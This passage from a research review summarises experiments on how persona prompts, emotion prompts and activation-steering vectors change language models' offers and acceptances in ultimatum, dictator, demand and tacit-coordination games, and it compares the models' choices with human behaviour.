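| Proposer | −0.57 | −0.70 |
| Responder | −0.29 | +0.46 |

The stronger prompts had a large effect on responders, so the models can adjust whether they accept an offer when the prompt spells out what the persona implies. The stronger prompts also made the responders less like people. With the original prompts, these five models had almost matched the human correlation of −0.31. Acceptance rates also moved further from the human rates in all five models.

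Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose. A psychologist simulating selfish people needs agents that sometimes reject offers out of spite, while a company that wants an agent to enforce a fairness norm needs one that reliably rejects unfair offers. The stronger prompts come closer to meeting the company's need, and they resemble a fairness instruction more than a personality description. Naming the lowest acceptable share, such as 40%, would be even more precise.

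Researchers can also steer responders by changing the model's internal activity. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) found that this often works better than a basic persona prompt.

### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1

Ferraz and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, collecting 200 decisions from each model in each role. As proposers, both models always chose the equal split at levels 1 and 2 and never at levels 3 to 5.

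The sudden change results partly from the design. A person who balances self-interest against the interests of others might want to offer 14 of the 40 euros, but the only options were 20 and 8. A model that leaned only slightly toward self-interest would therefore look as selfish as a ruthless one.

As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every offer at every level, while GPT-4.1 switched between accepting and rejecting without a clear pattern. GPT-5.1 thus followed a fairness norm in its own offers but did not enforce one on others. An opponent who knew this could exploit it by offering 8 euros every time.

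However, testing a single offer can miss a change in what a responder is willing to accept. If the fair persona raised GPT-5.1's minimum from 1 euro to 7, the model would still accept an offer of 8 euros. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by asking the responder for the lowest offer it would accept. Ferraz and colleagues also tried the stronger prompts only on open-weight models, so GPT-5.1 might reject low offers if told to punish them.

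### How often would two such agents disagree?

Ferraz and colleagues did not have the proposers and responders play each other, so the disagreement rates and average earnings below are rough estimates calculated from their figures. If responders always accept equal splits, the chance of disagreement is the chance that the proposer offers 80:20 multiplied by the chance that the responder rejects that offer. The table calls level 1 "fair" and level 5 "selfish", and average earnings count a disagreement as zero.

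| Proposer | Responder | Calculation | Chance of disagreement | Proposer's average earnings | Responder's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Fair | 0.832 × 0.311 | 26% | €21.70 | €7.90 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 0.832 × 0.246 | 20% | €23.40 | €8.40 |
| Fair | Fair | 0.088 × 0.311 | 3% | €20.20 | €18.70 |
| Fair | Selfish | 0.088 × 0.246 | 2% | €20.40 | €18.80 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the proposer's prompt. When the responder is fair, replacing a selfish proposer with a fair one cuts disagreement from 26% to 3%. This change costs the proposer's side 1.50 euros on average and earns the responder's side almost 11. When the proposer is selfish, replacing a selfish responder with a fair one makes disagreement slightly more likely and leaves both sides with a little less money.

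An 80:20 offer earns the proposer less than an equal split only if fair responders reject it more than 37.5% of the time. They reject it only 31% of the time, so a proposer that cares only about money still does better by offering 80:20. These responders therefore lose money by rejecting unfair offers without making equal splits the more profitable choice for proposers.

The four pairings ranked in the same order in Guo's experiment, where the two sides actually played each other. The selfish proposer and fair responder also disagreed most often there, but the responder's prompt mattered much more than in this calculation.

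The calculation assumes that the two decisions are independent, so a proposer cannot adjust its offer to the responder it faces. It also assumes that nobody rejects an equal split. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, since responders saw only the 80:20 offer.

The biggest simplification is pooling rates across 17 very different models. Suppose half of the models always made 80:20 offers and always accepted them, while the other half always offered equal splits and always rejected 80:20. The pooled rates would give a 25% chance of disagreement, which is correct for models paired at random, but two copies of the same model would never disagree. If the models that made 80:20 offers were instead the ones that rejected them, two copies of the same model would disagree half the time, on average across the models. The estimates therefore apply to models drawn at random from this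 group. For example, two copies of GPT-5.1 would never disagree under the same assumptions, because GPT-5.1 accepted every 80:20 offer.

### Emotion prompts

Prompts can also make responders stricter without mentioning fairness. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) prompted versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 to simulate particular emotions. They then presented the models with every whole-dollar offer below half the pot, for pots of 5 to 15 dollars, 47 offers in all.

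Sadness and disgust increased rejections in most of the models, as they do in people. The clearest exception was a version of Olmo 3 that did not reason before answering. Sadness also made the models that did reason give away more in the dictator game. Sadness thus had somewhat similar effects to telling a model to be fair.

Emotion prompts would be a clumsy way to instill a norm, though. In other tasks, Tak and colleagues found that the prompts' effects were often extreme and hard to adjust. For example, Qwen3 almost never gambled when told to feel fear, even mild fear.

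Tak and colleagues also point out that training data probably includes descriptions of how emotions affect the ultimatum game, so the models may have learned that sad people reject unfair offers and imitated that behavior.

### Paying to punish on someone else's behalf

A responder who rejects a low offer may be defending a norm or reacting to an insult. Economists separate these motives by letting an onlooker punish instead. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), one player divided 30 points with another, who had to accept. The onlooker had 10 points and could spend between 0 and 9 of them to cancel the first player's earnings. Punishing did not benefit the second player.

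Liu and colleagues compared 1,017 people with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played the game 1,017 times, each time with a persona based on one participant's age, gender and questionnaire results. The divisions ranged from 15–15 to 20–10.

All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models rarely punished 15–15 splits but punished 16–14 almost as readily as 20–10. Cost also affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more. Of the four models, the two that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were the most sensitive to cost.

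Part of this severity came from requiring every player to rate how they felt about the division before deciding. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, both people and models punished less. The step affected GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models more than it affected people, and o3-mini about as much.

Liu and colleagues conclude that something like emotion guides the models' decisions. But asking a model how it feels about an unfair division also hints that the unfairness matters. They ruled out the possibility that any extra task would have the same effect on people, because participants who solved a math problem punished less than those who rated their feelings.

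These onlookers seem much stricter than the responders in Ferraz and colleagues' experiment, who accepted 80% of the 80:20 offers overall. A direct comparison is risky because the two studies used mostly different models, but differences between the games could also matter. The onlooker only judges the division, and one of its two options is called "punish". The responder decides whether to take 8 euros, so the prompt presents the choice as one about its own money.

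An all-or-nothing rule would also cause trouble in a negotiation. A responder that rejected 47 dollars out of 100 just as it would reject 20 would give up 47 dollars to protest a shortfall of 3. People avoid many such losses because they weigh the size of the unfairness against the cost of punishing it. An agent that enforces a norm needs to do the same, or at least to set its threshold for rejection somewhat below one half.

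### Personas built from survey data

Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, tried to give models a realistic mixture of attitudes. They based their personas on a survey of 1,000 people in the United States, which used questions and games played for money to measure 21 traits, such as altruism, patience, dislike of having less than others and willingness to punish. Each persona listed one person's scores, age, gender, country and result on a short reasoning test. A shorter version listed only six of the traits.

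GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro played a one-shot ultimatum game with 100 coins worth 10 cents each. As responders, they accepted or rejected 1,000 offers that people had made in an earlier experiment. Without personas, all three accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. With personas, they rejected more low offers, and their acceptance rate rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people.

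To measure the improvement, Kitadai and colleagues calculated how far the models' choices would have to shift to match the human ones. With the better of the two personas for each model, this distance fell by 58% to 69% for responders but only by 14% to 33% for proposers. The more detailed persona was not always better. Gemini's distance as a responder fell by 64% with six traits but only 24% with all 21, perhaps because it applied each trait too literally and rejected too many offers.

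In the proposer role, GPT-4o's most common offer rose from about 40 coins to 50. Gemini had offered almost exactly 40 every time and now mostly offered 50. Only Claude's offers became noticeably more varied.

Kitadai and colleagues' personas affected responders more than proposers, while Ferraz and colleagues found the reverse. The content of the personas may explain the difference. A score for disliking having less, or for willingness to punish, bears directly on whether to reject a low offer, whereas a general description of selfishness can justify either accepting or rejecting it. A proposer has to combine its own attitudes with a guess about the responder, and Kitadai and colleagues' personas contain no information about the responder.

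The survey participants and the ultimatum players were different people, so the study can show that 1,000 personas together produce a humanlike spread of choices, but not that any one persona plays like the person it describes. In a stricter test, the same people would complete the survey and play the game, and researchers would check whether the personas of those who rejected low offers also reject low offers.

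## Changing generosity inside the model instead of in the prompt

Researchers can change the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt, instead of adding a persona to the prompt. Cook and colleagues found that control vectors, which work this way, changed offers more reliably than personas did.

Prompts also work by changing these numbers, which are the only link between the words a model reads and its answer. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures an instruction's effect by running a model with and without the instruction and subtracting one set of numbers from the other. Once researchers know what a persona changes inside a model, they can make the same change directly and test whether the model also plays other games differently.

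### Features, patching and steering vectors

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, has 32 layers (processing steps), each with its own list of numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each contributes to many signals.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's list of numbers as a sum of "features" from a large dictionary. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognizable meaning. For example, Fan and colleagues found that one of the most active features in a model playing the ultimatum game was labeled "Formal offer and counteroffer language in negotiations".

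A feature can be active when a model gives generously without causing the generosity. Activation patching tests whether it is a cause. The researcher runs the model with a generous prompt and records the features' values, then runs it with a selfish prompt and replaces some of the values with the recorded ones. If the model then gives more, those features affect how much it gives.

Patching needs a matching run to copy from, but a steering vector does not. Suppose a layer produced only three numbers, which were 2, 5 and 1 after the word "generous" and 2, 1 and 4 after "selfish". Subtracting gives a vector of 0, 4 and −3. The researcher can add this vector to the model's activity after any prompt:

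h′ = h + αf

Here h is the original activity, f is the vector and α sets the strength of the steering. If a neutral prompt produced activity of 2, 4 and 2, steering with α = 0.5 would change it to 2, 6 and 0.5. A negative α steers the model toward selfishness.

### What one word changes

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used all three methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They called the model a "generous decision maker", a "selfish decision maker" or just a "decision maker", and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The model had to divide 100 dollars with another player and answer with a single whole number.

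They calculated the gift from the ten most likely next words or numbers instead of collecting many answers. They kept the valid amounts and averaged them, weighted by probability. If "50" had a probability of 60%, "0" had 20% and nothing else was a valid amount, the gift would be $37.50.

Llama gave away 46.4% of the money with the neutral prompt, 49.1% with the generous one and 22.1% with the selfish one. The generous prompt raised the share by less than 3 percentage points, while the selfish prompt lowered it by about 24. Llama already split the money almost equally with the neutral prompt, and it seems to have interpreted generosity as giving half rather than everything.

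To find the features behind the difference, Zhang and colleagues compared the model's activity just before it answered the generous and selfish prompts. They repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts, which changed the amount of money, reworded the task or used synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept a feature only if it was among the strongest in its layer for all nine pairs and always pointed in the same direction. From these, they selected the top 2,048, or 0.024% of the features in the dictionary. Many were in the middle layers, especially around layer 20.

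They then checked how active these features were in other tasks. They classed 328 as "System 2" because they were relatively more active in tasks that require several steps of reasoning, such as school math problems. Another 327 were classed as "System 1" because they were relatively more active in quicker judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. The table shows the results of keeping the generous prompt but setting some of the features to their values from the selfish run.

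| Features replaced | Fall in the average gift |
|---|---|
| System 2 (deliberate reasoning) | 10.3 points |
| System 1 (quick judgments) | 1.0 points |
| A random set of the same size from the remaining candidates | 0.6 points |

The random set is a demanding comparison because its features had also passed the screening. Patching the other way, from the generous run into the selfish one, had similar effects with the sign reversed. The two prompts' gifts differ by 27 points, and patching the 328 reasoning features closed a little under two fifths of that gap. The rest of the persona's effect must depend on other features or on combinations of them.

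Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness may depend more on deliberation than on automatic responses, as in theories that people need self-control to share. But the reasoning tasks included math problems with numerical answers, while none of the quick-judgment tasks required a number, so some of the 328 features may have more to do with numbers than with deliberation.

The feature labels have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues labeled features by checking the words each one made more likely against a list, in which "zero", "0" and "small" count as self-interest and "50", "half" and "middle" count as fairness. In a game where the usual answers are 0 and 50, a feature that promotes "50" could represent fairness or just prepare the model to write that number. The researchers warn that their labels are descriptive and don't show that the model thinks as people do.

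### From the dictator game to other games

Zhang and colleagues next combined the 655 System 1 and System 2 features into a steering vector and applied it in other games, using prompts with no persona. One was the trust game, in which an investor can send part of 100 dollars to another player, who receives triple the amount and may send some back. The model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered toward generosity and 2.8% when steered toward selfishness.

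The vector also increased contributions to a shared fund. In the ultimatum game, it raised both the offers the model made and the lowest offer the model would accept as responder. Pushing in the selfish direction lowered both. The paper describes only the direction of these ultimatum game changes, so it is unclear whether they were large enough to matter in a negotiation.

The result for responders is surprising if the vector represents generosity. A generous Ben should accept less so that Ann can keep more, but the vector made the model demand more. A preference for equal splits, a tendency to write larger numbers, or a tendency to write numbers closer to 50 would each explain why both offers and demands rose.

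Zhang and colleagues tested whether the vector simply changed numerical answers by applying it to three short puzzles. One was to find the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost 12 dollars together and the bat costs 10 dollars more than the ball. Steering hardly changed the answers, so the vector doesn't affect every number the model writes.

This is a fairly weak test, because each puzzle has one correct answer and the model may have been too confident for steering to change its response. A tendency to write larger numbers would be easier to see in a task without a correct answer. The researchers ran two such tasks. In one, the model divided 100 dollars between a safe and a risky investment, and in the other, between today and next year. They plot the results but don't discuss whether steering changed them.

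### A general disposition or a familiar game?

The vector, which captures the persona's effect inside the model, worked in several games. This suggests that the persona changes more than the model's answer to one well-known game. However, these games are all famous, and Zhang and colleagues worded their prompts very similarly, always asking for "ONLY an integer x".

Sun and Zhang provide better evidence in *Persona Vectors in Games*, because they built their altruism vector without using games. They had Qwen 2.5-7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas about things like charity, volunteering and helping coworkers, with instructions encouraging either selfless or self-interested answers. The vector was the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of answer.

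Adding this vector raised the model's average gift in the dictator game from 15 dollars out of 100 to as much as 55. It also raised ultimatum offers and the compensation the model paid a player after causing that player to lose 100 dollars. The vector came from dilemmas about coworkers, so it is unlikely to reflect a memorized answer to the dictator game. Cook and colleagues' vectors, which came from a currency trade, also worked in the dictator game.

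Sun and Zhang also found that when they used an ordinary prompt to tell the model to be altruistic and then had it play the games, its activity moved in the direction of the vector. A persona that names a value therefore probably changes something more general than the answer to one game, at least in this model.

Pushing Qwen moderately away from altruism made it only slightly more selfish, and pushing harder made it offer more money in both the dictator and ultimatum games. So the push doesn't simply move the model along a scale from generous to selfish. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model.

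Moderate steering may also have had a weak effect for the simpler reason that Qwen gave little to begin with, so it had less room to become selfish, just as Llama had little room to move toward an equal split. This wouldn't explain why stronger steering raised Qwen's offers, but the answers also became less coherent at high strengths. Sometimes the reasoning didn't match the choice, and sometimes the model switched between English and Chinese.

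Steering can also change what a model writes more than what it does. In the compensation game, the strongest steering toward altruism tripled the altruism rating another model gave the answers but raised the amount paid by only half. Judging the vector by the tone of the answers would greatly overestimate its effect on payments.

Sun and Zhang also built a vector for expecting altruism from others. It had a larger effect than the original altruism vector on the model's predictions of what other players would give. The two vectors overlap, but researchers may be able to adjust an ultimatum proposer's generosity at least partly independently of its expectations of the responder.

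### Steering responders

Ferraz and colleagues found that selfish personas had little average effect on how often responders accepted a low offer, but Fan and colleagues found a large effect with an altruistic persona. Fan's team had Llama 3.3 70B respond to offers ranging from 10 to 90 out of 100 tokens, with 40 simulated agents in each condition.

| Condition | Approximate offer at which the model starts to accept |
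|---|---|
| No persona | 30 |
| Altruistic persona | 10 |
| Six worked examples that all reject | 40 |
| Six worked examples that all accept | 10 |
| Steering with a probe | 30 to 60, depending on strength |

The worked examples showed other offers, each with reasoning and a decision. The altruistic persona accepted even the lowest offer in the experiment, so its minimum acceptable offer may have been below 10.

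A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from a model's internal activity. Fan and colleagues trained one to distinguish offers the model accepted from offers it rejected, and labeled acceptance as "high altruism". They then used the direction it learned as a steering vector. By adjusting the vector's strength, they could make the model demand as much as 60 tokens before accepting an offer.

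The label "altruism" is doubtful. The training prompts apparently differed only in the size of the offer, so the probe may have learned to detect an acceptable offer rather than an altruistic attitude. Steering would then make the model treat the same offer as better or worse. This could still be useful to a company that wants a responder with a particular minimum acceptable offer.

Fan and colleagues also strengthened a sparse autoencoder feature labeled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions", which made it the most active feature. They say that this changed the model's behavior but give no acceptance threshold for it. With the altruistic persona, the minimum offer fell from about 30 to 10, but the three most active features were the same as with no persona. A list of the most active features can therefore miss whatever is changing the model's decision.

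Steering may affect responders more consistently than a selfish persona does because it avoids the ambiguity of the word "selfish". Building a vector from the difference between large and small gifts, or between accepted and rejected offers, fixes the direction of steering. The researcher may still misunderstand what the vector represents. Zhang and colleagues' "generous" direction made responders demand more, whereas Fan and colleagues counted accepting less as altruism.

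Prompts can also work well when their meaning is clear. "Altruistic" is less ambiguous than "selfish" for a responder, since accepting a low offer helps the proposer. Ferraz and colleagues' stronger prompts, which spelled out how each persona should respond, also had a large effect. Steering's advantage over personas is uncertain for responders because Zhang and colleagues did not report what their model would accept when the prompt called it selfish. A fair comparison would test that persona and the selfish direction of the vector on the same model with the same offers.

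### Small adjustments and emotions

Small changes in behavior can be easier to make by intervening inside the model than by prompting. Fan and colleagues also had their model choose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a prize that varied in size. Without steering, the model gambled once the prize exceeded about 125 tokens. Describing the agent as "barely" inclined to take risks had no effect, but "slightly" made it gamble for a prize of only 20 to 25 tokens, less than the guaranteed amount. With a probe, they could set the prize at which the model started gambling anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

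In the ultimatum game, however, prompting also gave gradual control. As Fan and colleagues raised the share of worked examples in which the responder accepted, the smallest offer the model would accept fell from about 40 tokens to 10. A company that can't change a model's internal activity could use this method instead.

Tak and colleagues found a similar contrast with emotions. The fear prompt almost stopped Qwen3 from gambling, while a fear vector made it gamble less, but its choices still depended on the size of the prize. After a prompt, the model's written reasoning was about how a frightened person should act, while after steering, the reasoning itself sounded frightened. The vectors' effects were more humanlike than the prompts' but smaller and less reliable.

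Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, steered six models of up to 9 billion parameters toward anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness in the dictator and ultimatum games. They trained a small set of extra weights whose effect depends on the surrounding text, rather than adding a fixed vector. For each emotion, they checked whether dictators' gifts, proposers' offers and responders' acceptance rates moved in the same direction as in people.

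A match earned two points and an unclear change earned one, for a maximum of 30. On five of the six models, MetaSteer scored higher than emotion prompts from an earlier study. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it scored 20 and the prompts scored 14. Across all six models, MetaSteer averaged 17.8 and the prompts averaged 15.2. But a method whose effects were equally likely to match or contradict the human direction would average 15, so the prompts did no better than chance and MetaSteer only slightly better. The scores also don't measure the size of the changes.

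### The limits of small open models

These methods require access to a model's internal activity, so academics mostly study open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters, and Sun and Zhang used one with 7 billion. Fan and colleagues used one with 70 billion, and they obtained similar results when they repeated the probe experiment on a small Qwen model. None of these experiments shows whether the same vectors exist in the strongest commercial models.

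Models that reason before answering may also respond differently. Zhang and colleagues required a single number, so their model could not reconsider its choice in writing. Reasoning might correct or strengthen a push toward generosity. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models were more sensitive to emotional steering, partly because they could use their reasoning to justify the emotion.

Fan and colleagues warn that steering can also produce nonsense or activate unrelated features if it strengthens a feature too much. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites earlier studies in which steering vectors had limited benefits, caused harmful side effects or generalized poorly to unfamiliar inputs.

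A fixed vector also pushes in the same direction whatever the model is reading. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses from several directions depending on the model's current activity. On a test of truthful and informative answers, it scored an average of 9.9% higher than the best method that used the same intervention for every input. This could matter in a negotiation, where a push that leads to a sensible opening offer may be wrong after the other side has made several concessions.

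## Simultaneous division without communication

In the demand game, both players choose without seeing an offer, so a fairness norm prevents disagreement only if they independently demand compatible shares. Language models are fairly good at choosing the same option as a similar model, mostly because similar models tend to give the same answers. There is much less evidence that telling them to be cooperative or greedy changes how well they divide things.

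### Matching answers without talking

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find focal points. It used 28 multiple-choice questions from a 2010 study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options in one question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

Each question has three versions. In the "pick" version, players choose an option and earn the points shown on it. In the "guess" version, they try to guess what a partner chose. In the "coordinate" version, both players earn the points if they choose the same option and get nothing otherwise.

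The coordination index is the chance that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If n players answer and m₁ of them choose the first option, m₂ the second and so on, then

CI = [m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose ten people answer the question above. Six choose Saturday night, three choose Friday lunchtime and one chooses Monday morning. The top of the fraction is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 and the bottom is 10 × 9 = 90, so the index is 0.4. Aharon and colleagues then multiply the index by the number of options, which is five here, to get a normalized score of 2. Random choices would score about 1, and full agreement would score 5.

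Each model was asked every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The table shows average normalized scores for three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, pooled together, and two 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. The "culture" prompt told the model that it was in, or came from, the city in question.

| Questions | Players | Pick | Coordinate | Coordinate, with culture prompt |
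|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | People | 1.12 | 1.85 | – |
| Amsterdam | Llama | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.59 |
| Amsterdam | Qwen | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | People | 1.20 | 2.18 | – |
| Nottingham | Llama | 2.21 | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| Nottingham | Qwen | 1.99 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

People hardly beat chance when they had no reason to match, and did much better when they tried to. The models scored about 2 even when they had no reason to match, and trying to match added less than 0.3. Most of the models' success therefore comes from giving similar answers even without trying to match, rather than from thinking about the partner.

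This also explains why Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family coordinate much better than a mixed group. They attribute it to the low diversity of the family's answers. (The paper says that people still beat single families at coordinating in Nottingham, but its own table puts Llama ahead.)

Answering alike is less useful in the demand game. If two copies of a model both demand 60 dollars out of 100, they get nothing, and if both demand 40, they leave 20 dollars unclaimed. Identical demands use the whole pot only if each is half. If the fair division is 70–30, one player has to demand 70 dollars and the other 30, and a shared habit of answering alike won't produce that.

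### Models and people notice different things

Most people trying to match another person's choice among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option was listed first. When Aharon and colleagues added a "saliency" prompt, which recommended an option "entirely different from the others", the models favored Ontario, the only one in Canada. Two models given this prompt would usually match each other but would not usually match a person.

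Something similar happened with a list of prizes. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose "win money", while the models most often chose "win chocolate". With the saliency prompt, the models' most common choice became "win nothing", which is different from the other options.

A high score within a group of models is therefore weak evidence of how well they would coordinate with people. Aharon and colleagues tested this by mixing answers from people and GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the coordinate version, the mixed group's normalized score was 0.54 lower than the people's in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The culture prompt reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49.

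The culture prompt worked best where the answer was a widely shared convention. With it, the models chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74 out of a possible 5, so two random answers matched about 95% of the time. The prompt did not help with Florida. It also changed the model's partner from "another LLM" to a human from the same city, so some of the improvement could come from imagining a human partner.

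GPT-oss has low, medium and high reasoning settings, and the higher ones gave no clear improvement. At the high setting, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a convoluted argument for choosing the first item on the list, which does not help players coordinate when each sees a different order. When asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Most people chose 2000 when they had to guess a partner's choice. With the culture prompt and high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league.

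A clever reason for an answer helps only if the partner is likely to think of the same one. This is probably less of a problem when two players in identical positions divide money. When the players' contributions are unequal, a model that reasons for longer could think of more rules for fair division and have more trouble choosing one.

### Dividing discs on a board

Both players want the same thing in the matching questions, but their interests conflict in the Bargaining Table, a game Aharon and colleagues also used. Two players, Blue and Orange, each have a square on a 9 × 9 board scattered with discs of different values. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to Blue or Orange. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

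The first board has five discs worth 12 points in total. Two discs worth 3 each lie closer to Blue, and three worth 3, 2 and 1 lie closer to Orange. If both players assign each disc to the nearer player, each earns 6. If both claim every disc, each loses 2.4. If Blue claims every disc while Orange claims only the three closer to it, Blue earns 6 but loses 1.2 in penalties, and Orange earns nothing and loses 1.2.

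Greed doesn't pay on that board if Orange is certain to follow the rule, but it takes only a little doubt to change this. Let p be the chance that Orange assigns a disc worth v to Blue. Blue then expects

- pv − 0.2(1 − p)v from claiming the disc
- −0.2pv from giving it to Orange

Claiming is better whenever p is more than 1/7. Conceding is also risky, because Blue incurs a penalty if both players give the disc away.

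The partners' choices came from an earlier experiment by Mizrahi and colleagues (2020), in which 93 university students played ten such boards. Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B play Blue against these recorded choices. The "vanilla" prompt only explained the game. The other prompts added one of these instructions:

- **Greedy:** "Try to maximize your own payoff."
- **Cooperative:** try to be cooperative and "aim to maximize the total payoff of both players".
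- **Saliency:** predict what the partner will do and favor the discs that the partner probably won't claim.

The table shows payoffs averaged over the ten boards and the three reasoning settings. The last three rows show how a person and two fixed strategies did as Blue.

| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Partner's payoff | Sum | Value Blue claimed | Value lost to clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
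| 20B, vanilla | 28.5 | 18.8 | 47.3 | 63% | 39% |
| 20B, cooperative | 29.9 | 18.1 | 48.0 | 65% | 38% |
| 20B, greedy | 25.3 | 15.0 | 40.3 | 63% | 44% |
| 20B, saliency | 24.3 | 26.4 | 50.7 | 51% | 37% |
| 120B, vanilla | 28.5 | 32.0 | 60.6 | 50% | 30% |
| 120B, cooperative | 29.1 | 32.9 | 62.0 | 50% | 29% |
| 120B, greedy | 27.3 | 31.5 | 58.8 | 49% | 31% |
| 120B, saliency | 28.4 | 33.3 | 61.6 | 49% | 29% |
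| A person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 | 50% | 36% |
| Always follows the nearness rule | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 | 51% | 26% |
| Always claims everything | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 | 100% | 53% |

The last two columns are estimated from the payoffs. When both players always claim everything, each loses 20.8 points, so the discs must be worth 104 in total. Neither player gets the value of a disputed disc, and together they lose another 40% of it, so their payoffs add up to 104 minus 1.4 times the value of the disputed discs. The payoffs of the player who claimed everything imply that the partners kept discs worth about 55 points for themselves and assigned 49 to Blue. The value Blue claimed is then 55 plus Blue's payoff minus the partner's.

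### What the greedy prompt did

The greedy prompt lowered the model's own payoff, from 28.5 to 25.3 for the small model and to 27.3 for the large one. It did not make the models greedier, as both claimed about the same share of the value as they had with the vanilla prompt. They seem to have earned less because they chose discs that fitted the partner's choices less often.

The strategy of claiming everything earned 37.5, more than either model earned with any prompt, because the partners assigned Blue nearly half of the value, far more than 1/7. This gain came at the partner's expense, and the strategy would have done very badly against another player who also claimed everything.

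The cooperative prompt had little effect either. One reason may be that it does not favor any particular division. The total is 104 however the players divide the discs, as long as they agree, so a model trying to maximize the total still has to guess which division its partner will choose. The nearness rule supplies a guess, and a player who always followed it lost less to clashes than either model did with any prompt. The advantage was greater in the Orange role, where the rule produced a total of 75.7, compared with 61.3 for GPT-oss-120B.

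The saliency prompt had the largest effect, though only on the small model. With this prompt, GPT-oss-20B claimed about half of the value instead of 63%, which raised its partner's payoff by 7.6 points and lowered its own by 4.2. The large model already claimed half without being told to. With the vanilla prompt, the large model's total was 13 points higher than the small model's, while changing the prompt moved the large model's total by at most 2 points.

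The amount of reasoning again made little difference overall. Averaged over both models, the vanilla total was 53.1 at low reasoning, 55.1 at medium and 53.6 at high. With the greedy prompt, however, the total rose from 46.6 at low reasoning to 51.0 at medium and stayed there at high.

The main limitation is that only one side had a prompt. The students had made their choices years earlier, so the experiment did not test two models that both had the cooperative prompt, or one with the cooperative prompt against one with the greedy prompt. Two models told to be cooperative might still clash often, although if both followed the nearness rule exactly, they could clash only over discs equally close to both.

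### Ten players and 100 gold coins

An older experiment gave every player the same prompt. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), ten copies of GPT-3.5 played Divide the Dollar, a demand game for more than two players, with a pot of 100 gold coins. They played 20 rounds and saw the total demanded after each one.

In the first round, the agents asked for about 10 coins each, the obvious focal point. They then asked for more after being paid and less after getting nothing, so the total kept swinging above and below 100.

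The score is 100 minus the average distance between the sum of the demands and 100. A score of 68 means the sum missed 100 by 32 coins on average.

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Default | 68.1 |
| "Cooperative and collaborative assistant" | 70.7 |
| "Selfish and greedy assistant" | 49.7 |
| Mathematician | 69.2 |
| Default, plus an instruction to think step by step | 83.4 |

The cooperative persona made no clear difference. Its score of 70.7 is within the range of 66.0 to 72.6 that Huang and colleagues got when they repeated the default experiment, while the selfish persona's score is far outside it. Rewording the default prompt in four other ways gave scores from 75.8 to 91.4, so it helped more than telling the agents to cooperate.

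The default prompt already told each agent to maximize its own gain "without causing the total sum of bids to exceed" the pot. This partly instructs agents to coordinate, so the cooperative persona may have had little further effect.

The score is also a poor measure of disagreement. A round in which the demands add up to 101 scores 99 even though everyone gets nothing, while a round in which they add up to 60 scores only 60 even though everyone is paid. The selfish agents probably asked for too much, but we can't tell from the score alone how often they ended up with nothing.

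Larger models of the time scored much higher with the default prompt. GPT-4 Turbo scored 98.1, GPT-4o 95.2 and Llama 3.1 405B 94.9, so their demands added up to nearly 100 in most rounds. Huang and colleagues did not report how a selfish or cooperative persona affects these models in this game. Because 10 coins each is an obvious answer, a strong model may find it without a fairness instruction.

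In another test, one player demanded 91 coins in every round. The other nine could be paid only if they asked for 1 coin each, and the GPT-3.5 agents lowered their demands. Stastny and colleagues described this weakness of flexible agents.

### Demand games between different models

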